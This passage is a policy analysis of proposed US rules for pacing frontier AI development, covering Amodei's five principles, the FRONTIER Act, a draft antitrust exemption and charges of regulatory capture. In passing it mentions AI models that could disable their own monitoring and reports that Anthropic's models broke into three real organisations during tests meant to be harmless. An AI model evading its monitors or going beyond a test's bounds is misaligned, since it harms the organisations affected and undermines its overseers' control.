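The exemption had not become law by 1 December. Chip exports to China had by then made AI the main subject of talks on a final defence bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) doesn't mention an antitrust exemption in its account of them. Negotiators could still add one, but that looks unlikely if neither the companies nor the party leaders are publicly pressing for it. The separate bill has not advanced either. *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (wtfvote.us, 2026) lists it as being with the Senate Judiciary Committee, and *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks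 Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026) lists no action on the House version since its introduction.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei asked for legislation on 30 November and not for another exemption. He doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, because one company that backs out can endanger everyone. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarise his five principles:

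1. *Risk assessment.* Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents publicly.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and other dangers to national security. The government could block a model that was too dangerous.
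3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders with access similar to an employee's would check whether companies follow the rules.
4. *Speed limits.* A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. *Pacing.* The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

The fourth and fifth principles would serve the same purpose as an agreement between the companies. If the law requires Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to wait 60 days, none of them has to rely on the others' promises, and customers can't sue them for conspiracy for complying. The companies would still need an exemption to agree privately to wait longer than the law required.

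The other three principles would give regulators the information to enforce those limits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already asked in June for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The waiting period and the link between progress and safeguards bring his legislative plan much closer to setting the pace of AI development.

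He wants federal law to set minimum standards, with states free to adopt stricter rules in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. Keeping liability would reduce the risk that companies stop worrying once they pass a weak federal test.

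thezvi is less confident about enforcement. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He expects that a company could likewise write one risk assessment for the law and another for real use. Someone must also decide who audits the assessments, and letting companies choose among licensed testers would bring back the problem that Gujarat had.

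The fifth principle leaves the hardest decisions to regulators, who would have to choose where to set the limits, how to measure capability and what counts as matching progress in safety. Amodei's outline specifies the length of the waiting period in days but gives no comparable number for pacing.

### What OpenAI's answer would require

Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree among themselves on the capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in reply to Amodei. Lehane's September remarks don't solve the legal problem this creates. The companies may not need a waiver to talk about safety, but a shared threshold would restrict when each one can train or release a model.

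OpenAI could avoid the problem by asking regulators to set the thresholds, as Amodei does. It could also ask an independent body to publish them and let each company decide alone whether to follow them. This second option would be safer in court, but a company could abandon the thresholds as soon as a rival got ahead.

### The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals

The most developed plan in the House began as a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo an outside audit twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three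 years.

The two then split the draft, partly because it would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as the Schiff and Banks bill. The act applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

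On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version. It would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, and it would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, so she may go ahead without him.

Neither version is reported to contain a waiting period or a cap on progress, so the FRONTIER Act would not slow companies down directly. Its audits could still make a later limit on the speed of AI development workable. If auditors had already recorded how much each company used AI to build AI, regulators would know the normal level and could detect a breach more easily.

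Other proposals would give the government more control over individual models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner for testing frontier models before deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. The Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a regulator could set common standards without private deals between companies, but only if the government kept enough control to stop the biggest companies from running it.

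In June, without new legislation, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. An order like this needs no agreement between companies and works within days. But it can single out one developer, and companies can't plan their safety work around a power that officials use unpredictably.

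### What Congress might pass

The elections of November 2026 made legislation more likely. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The firm still expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

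The vote counts in Congress support that caution. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. InfoCom notes that Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up. A law that slowed US companies down would therefore need his consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

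Senators have also disagreed about who should write the legislation. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that John Hickenlooper proposed a special Senate committee on AI, while Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint panel with the House. Some Democrats who were about to lead existing committees feared a new one would complicate work they had already begun. Van Hollen suggested that the existing committees continue with urgent bills while the new panel worked on longer-term ones. His arrangement would suit legislation on frontier AI, since Congress could pass audit requirements before agreeing on how to limit the pace of AI development.

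### The suit to halt development

A headline in the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* describes a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that aims to stop them from developing AI. If the plaintiffs won, a court order would require the companies to stop, so they would not need an agreement with one another.

Such a suit would be hard to win in a US federal court. Plaintiffs must normally show a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is imminent. A possible catastrophe that threatens everyone fits that test badly, especially when experts disagree widely about its probability. A judge would also have to decide which training runs count as dangerous and supervise the companies for years. An order would bind only the defendants, so competitors outside the case could continue.

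Several of the companies now face two lawsuits with opposing aims. The subscribers are suing over an alleged agreement to slow down, while the other plaintiffs want a court to make the companies stop. A clear statute could specify which delays the law requires and which it forbids, but neither lawsuit is likely to do so.

### What a defensible exemption would need

If Congress takes years to limit how fast AI is developed, a temporary antitrust exemption could let companies deal with specific dangers together in the meantime. Existing precedents contain some of the safeguards the exemption would need, but the Schiff and Banks bill omits most of them.

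| Condition | Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | Voluntary agreement under section 708 | Schiff and Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Information and help against cyber threats | Actions within an approved defence agreement | Six AI risks, including agreements to delay |
| Government presence | Not required | An official sponsors the agreement | Notice to the Justice Department only |
| Disclosure | No general public notice | Public notice of the agreement | Notice stays secret |
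| Open membership | No rule | Drafting meetings generally open, with exceptions | No rule |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 unless renewed | Five years, renewable | None |

The exemption should cover warnings, joint tests and delays that respond to a named danger. For example, if evaluators found that several companies' models could disable their own monitoring, the companies could agree not to release the models until they had fixed the flaw. A permanent cap on everyone's computing power would not end when a problem was fixed, so Congress should decide openly whether to impose one. The ban on price fixing and boycotts should apply to joint delays as well as to shared information.

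*Government presence.* Officials from both antitrust agencies should attend meetings about a delay. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the agencies and wait 30 days, and a similar rule could apply here. In an emergency, companies could begin at once, but their protection would end after 30 days unless officials approved the delay. Officials could abuse this power. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive. Companies might reasonably fear that approval would depend on political favour. Requiring officials to give written reasons and allowing companies to appeal would reduce that danger.

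*Disclosure.* The bill's sponsors have a reason to keep notices secret, because a notice might describe a weakness that attackers could use. But the companies could publish who had joined, what they had agreed to limit and when the limit would end, while keeping the technical details confidential. An embedded evaluator could then report whether each company had complied. With this information, customers could challenge a suspicious agreement and rivals could decide whether to join.

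*Open membership.* Any developer that can meet the same safety conditions should be allowed to join, including a small company or one that publishes its models' weights. The members should not make the conditions so expensive that only the leading developers can meet them. They also should not punish developers for staying out. A careless outsider could then undercut the agreement, but forcing outsiders to comply should be left to the law rather than to a group of their competitors.

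*Expiry.* Each agreement should end after a few months unless new evidence justifies renewing it, and the exemption itself should end after two or three years. Congress could then see which agreements companies had made and how they had used the time. An unrelated political dispute has repeatedly left the 2015 Act close to lapsing, so an AI exemption should protect any agreement already under way until that agreement's own end date. Otherwise, companies might have to abandon a safety measure halfway through because Congress missed a deadline.

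## What the companies stand to gain

Even a carefully drafted antitrust exemption would be worth money to the companies that use it, and the rules Amodei wants alongside it might be too. Critics call this regulatory capture, which strictly means that an industry has come to control the agency that supervises it. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion column in Townhall, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. No US agency licenses frontier AI yet, so the critics mean that leading companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves.

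The charge has three parts:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI are already ahead.
2. They ask for audits and tests that a large company can easily afford and a small one cannot.
3. They ask for permission to agree among themselves on how fast to advance.

The rules would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let existing companies compete less. FTC chairman Ferguson calls the combination "moat-digging".

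### Why a joint limit pays

Suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs $10 a unit to make. The price is $100 minus $1 for every unit they sell together. If each chooses its output independently, each sells 30 units at $40 and makes a $900 profit. If they agree to limit sales to 22.5 units each, each company's profit rises to about $1,013, but customers buy a quarter fewer units and pay $55 per unit, over a third more than before.

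Suppose a third company with the same costs enters and ignores the limit. It earns the most by also selling 22.5 units, which pushes the price down to $32.50 and cuts the other two companies' profits to about $506 each. An agreement to sell less is therefore worth far more to its members if something keeps outsiders out of the market.

In a slowdown, AI companies would limit improvements to their models, not the quantity they sell. They would gain mainly by spending less on competing with each other and by earning money from each model for longer before a better one replaced it. According to The Week's *Anthropic: investing in the apocalypse?*, Anthropic has pledged to spend $900 billion on data infrastructure in the coming years. Even a small cut in that spending could save it a lot, though chips it has already ordered would cost the same.

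Companies in a cartel face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies in a sincere safety agreement, so both arrangements need inspections, penalties and some way to bind outsiders. Amodei's requests for these measures therefore can't show which kind of agreement he has in mind.

Rules can also help a company by hurting its competitors more than they hurt it. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). An audit costing $5 million a year would be in line with the estimates for a thorough audit of a frontier developer. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* puts Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter at $16.96 billion. At that rate, the audit would cost Anthropic less than 0.01 per cent of its yearly revenue. It would cost 10 per cent of yearly revenue for a start-up that takes in $50 million a year.

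Sincere people may want the same rules as companies that stand to gain from them. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers liked the laws because they stood to make money when the legal shops closed for the day.

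When a self-interested group joins a principled one in backing a law, its influence often shows in the details. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations in the US had to remove a fixed share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned coal that contained little of it. Environmentalists backed the rule because they wanted cleaner air, while mining interests in the eastern states, where the coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. The environmentalists were right about sulphur, but Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the rule cost far more than it needed to.

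### The accusers and their interests

David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in a 13 September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and accused them of wanting evaluators to police competitors who are not at the frontier.

Sacks notes that both companies claim their lead is growing because AI now helps them build AI. If that is true, they would gain more by racing than by agreeing to slow down, which weakens his argument. The charge makes more sense if their lead is fragile, as the Townhall column assumes. It says open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and will catch up unless Washington prevents it. A company in that position would have a good commercial reason to want rules.

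Sacks has interests of his own, since he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in young technology companies. Such investors tend to lose when rules make it more expensive to start a business.

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objects mainly to who would write the rules. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write them. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he considers the risks real and wants the public and governments to lead, in consultation with industry. In November Amodei asked for legislation too, so the two men now disagree less about who should decide than their September exchange suggests.

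Cohere profits from distrust of the leading American AI companies. It sells models that customers can run on their own premises, beyond the reach of a foreign government or supplier. When a US government order forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, Cohere received a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Cohere has since agreed to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha, in a deal that values the combined business at about $20 billion.

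Other critics have no obvious commercial stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too want a structure for safety talks.

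### Project Glasswing

Some of the suspicion predates the September essay. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws to release generally. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses it to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In April an analysis in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1. According to AI Central, the analysis also noted that AI companies had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

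Consortium members get a model that their competitors can't buy. A security company that belongs could find flaws that an outside company would miss, and use that advantage to win customers. But giving defenders a head start requires excluding somebody, since anyone who can use the model to repair software can also use it to attack. So the question is whether Anthropic chose members for their importance to security or for their value as customers and allies.

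Critics also suspect that Anthropic used its Mythos model for lobbying. Alberto's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* describes how the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, began to consider government reviews of new models after Mythos appeared. Alberto also says Anthropic planned to release Mythos after all once OpenAI had better public models. If so, both competition and safety influenced the decision.

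The danger was real, however. Anthropic's models later broke into three actual organisations during tests that were supposed to be harmless. The exclusivity was also short, because in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as the first public model in the Mythos class.

### Flotations, revenue and shareholders

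Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering in history. Reports of how much it raised range from $81 billion to $119.5 billion, the figure given in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the seven founders filed to sell $1.96 billion of their own shares, including about $280 million each for Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. MarketBeat reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

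OpenAI has postponed its IPO until 2027. Clubic reports that Altman linked the delay to growing concerns about safety. Waiting could cost the company money if investors lose interest in AI, or earn it more if the market improves, so the delay is not clearly a sacrifice.

Several large technology companies own parts of the developers they compete with. The following figures come from a July 2026 AI Central article, published before Anthropic went public.

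| Investor | Reported stake or gain | How it also competes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI, with a share of revenue until 2030 and rights to its technology until 2032 | Sells its own AI products |
| Amazon | $16.8 billion added to first-quarter earnings by its Anthropic stake | Develops its own models |
| Alphabet | About $28.7 billion in unrealised AI-related gains in the same quarter | Owns Google DeepMind |

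Such stakes can weaken competition without any agreement. If Microsoft loses a customer to OpenAI, and OpenAI makes a profit of $100 from that customer, about $27 of it belongs to Microsoft, so Microsoft has slightly less reason to compete. But all three investors also rent out computing power, and a long slowdown in training would reduce demand for it. Their shareholdings therefore don't clearly make them supporters of a slowdown.

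### What the shares did on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published his second essay. The lower figures in some reports come from earlier in the day.

| Time | Price | Rise from Friday's close of $91.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | $96.62 | 5.2% |
| Early afternoon | $102.32 | 11.4% |
| Close | $106.45 | 15.9% |

MarketBeat's first report gives the opening price of Anthropic's shares, and Ámbito's *Anthropic se dispara y supera los u$s110 por primera vez* confirms that they closed at $106.45. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives $102.32 as the closing price, but it appeared at about 1:30 p.m. in New York, two and a half hours before trading ended.

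It is unclear whether investors expected the proposed rules to protect Anthropic. The shares were already recovering before the essay, and *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, says nobody can show that the essay caused the jump. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists two other pieces of good news, a higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue and the company's upcoming inclusion in stock indexes that many funds copy. It counts the training delay as bad news.

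The price was also volatile, falling to $73.85 on 25 November and reaching a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The rise on 30 November shows that the six-week delay did not frighten investors away, but not why Amodei ordered it.

### Four tests of restraint

Evidence about motives is useful only if a sincere company would be more likely to produce it than a calculating one. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or calculating, and that a sincere company would accept a short delay nine times in ten and a calculating one six times in ten. If the company accepts the delay, the observer should raise the probability that it is sincere from 50 to only 60 per cent. A greater sacrifice, which a calculating company would seldom make, would be more convincing.

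**Did the company take on a burden alone?** In September, Anthropic's only promise that didn't depend on its rivals was to let evaluators in. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) remarked that being watched is different from slowing down. By the end of November, Anthropic had added the six-week delay and the 14-day waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that this came less than two weeks after the flotation.

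Amodei continued his warnings after the share sale and made a real sacrifice, which counts against the theory that the warnings were only advertising for the sale. A sceptic could reply that he announced the delay only once the company had investors' money. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed the September essay for the share sale.

OpenAI also bore costs alone when it halted training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that cared only about profit might have done much the same.

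The proposed rules would mostly spare small companies. The framework Anthropic published in June would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt however powerful its model. For a company just over the revenue limit, a $5 million audit would cost about 1 per cent of revenue.

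Anthropic's own waiting period is even more favorable to challengers. It applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", so a company still catching up would never have to wait under the same rule. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep rivals behind.

Open-weight developers have more reason to worry. Anthropic's framework includes security requirements for model weights, and a company can't protect weights that it gives away. A large developer such as Meta might have to change its business, while Anthropic already keeps its weights secret. Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that Anthropic was notably absent from a July letter supporting open-weight models, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised and Cohere signed. Anthropic may sincerely think open weights are dangerous, but a strict rule on weights would also remove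 some of its cheapest competition.

The Townhall column complained in September that Amodei had said nothing about product liability. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more than audits. Amodei's November principles would preserve that liability and allow stricter state laws, but he accepted responsibility only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, which is roughly what existing law already requires. Promising to pay for serious harm even when the company had taken reasonable care would have been a larger concession.

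Anthropic's record on state law is less consistent. In June it was willing to let Congress override state law if the federal rules were at least as strict. A draft bill then leaked from the company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei's November position is stricter than either, but the text his lobbyists bring to Congress will be better evidence of Anthropic's position than his essay.

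Anthropic has kept releasing models. Pacing as Amodei defines it allows this, so the company has not yet had to give up much growth. The Week quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who expects Anthropic to spend the money from its flotation on computing power "to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do". If Anthropic does that and keeps only a 14-day wait, its restraint will look small compared with how much it speeds up AI development.

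Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. thezvi agrees that this is sometimes true but says that at other times circumstances dictate what the company does. In the September essay, Amodei acknowledged the accusations of regulatory capture and wrote that Anthropic tried to put "prudence over profit". But he also promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That promise is a sensible way to win over rivals, but restraint on those terms would require companies to give up very little.

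The results of these tests are mixed. Anthropic's proposals fit poorly with the crude version of the charge, that it wants to overload start-ups with paperwork. They fit better with the view that it fears the technology, wants to stay ahead and prefers rules it can accept. Roger Alford, the former antitrust official, says the laboratories want an exemption because they don't want to slow down alone while their rivals continue at full speed. That concern would apply as strongly to a sincere company as to a greedy one.

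### What a mixed motive should change

Readers can judge most of Amodei's proposals without settling his motives. If untested models can break into computer networks, they can do so even if the person warning about them owns shares in a competitor. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value and still finds weaknesses in the plan. Likewise, Sacks and Gomez's interests don't make them wrong about cartels.

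Motives matter when the public has to rely on someone's word. Only Anthropic knows what its unreleased models can do, and it gains if lawmakers believe those models justify rules that suit it. Congress should therefore ask an outside evaluator to confirm the company's claims about them before acting on those claims.

The sulphur law suggests a second precaution. Lawmakers should specify the result they want, such as a model that testers can't turn into a weapon, and let developers choose how to achieve it. If the law required the safeguards that Anthropic already uses, a rival would gain nothing from having a cheaper method that was just as safe. Open-weight and smaller developers should be able to challenge a draft rule in public before it takes effect, but they shouldn't have a veto, because they have interests of their own.

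Exempting small companies also creates a safety risk. Training methods keep improving, so a developer with little revenue may soon be able to build a model as dangerous as today's best. Anthropic proposes reviewing its thresholds every year and eventually basing them on capability, which could bring such a company under the rules long before it could afford to comply. The regulator could pay for that company's tests with fees charged to all developers in proportion to their revenue. Dangerous models would then undergo the same tests regardless of who built them, and the largest companies would pay most of the cost.
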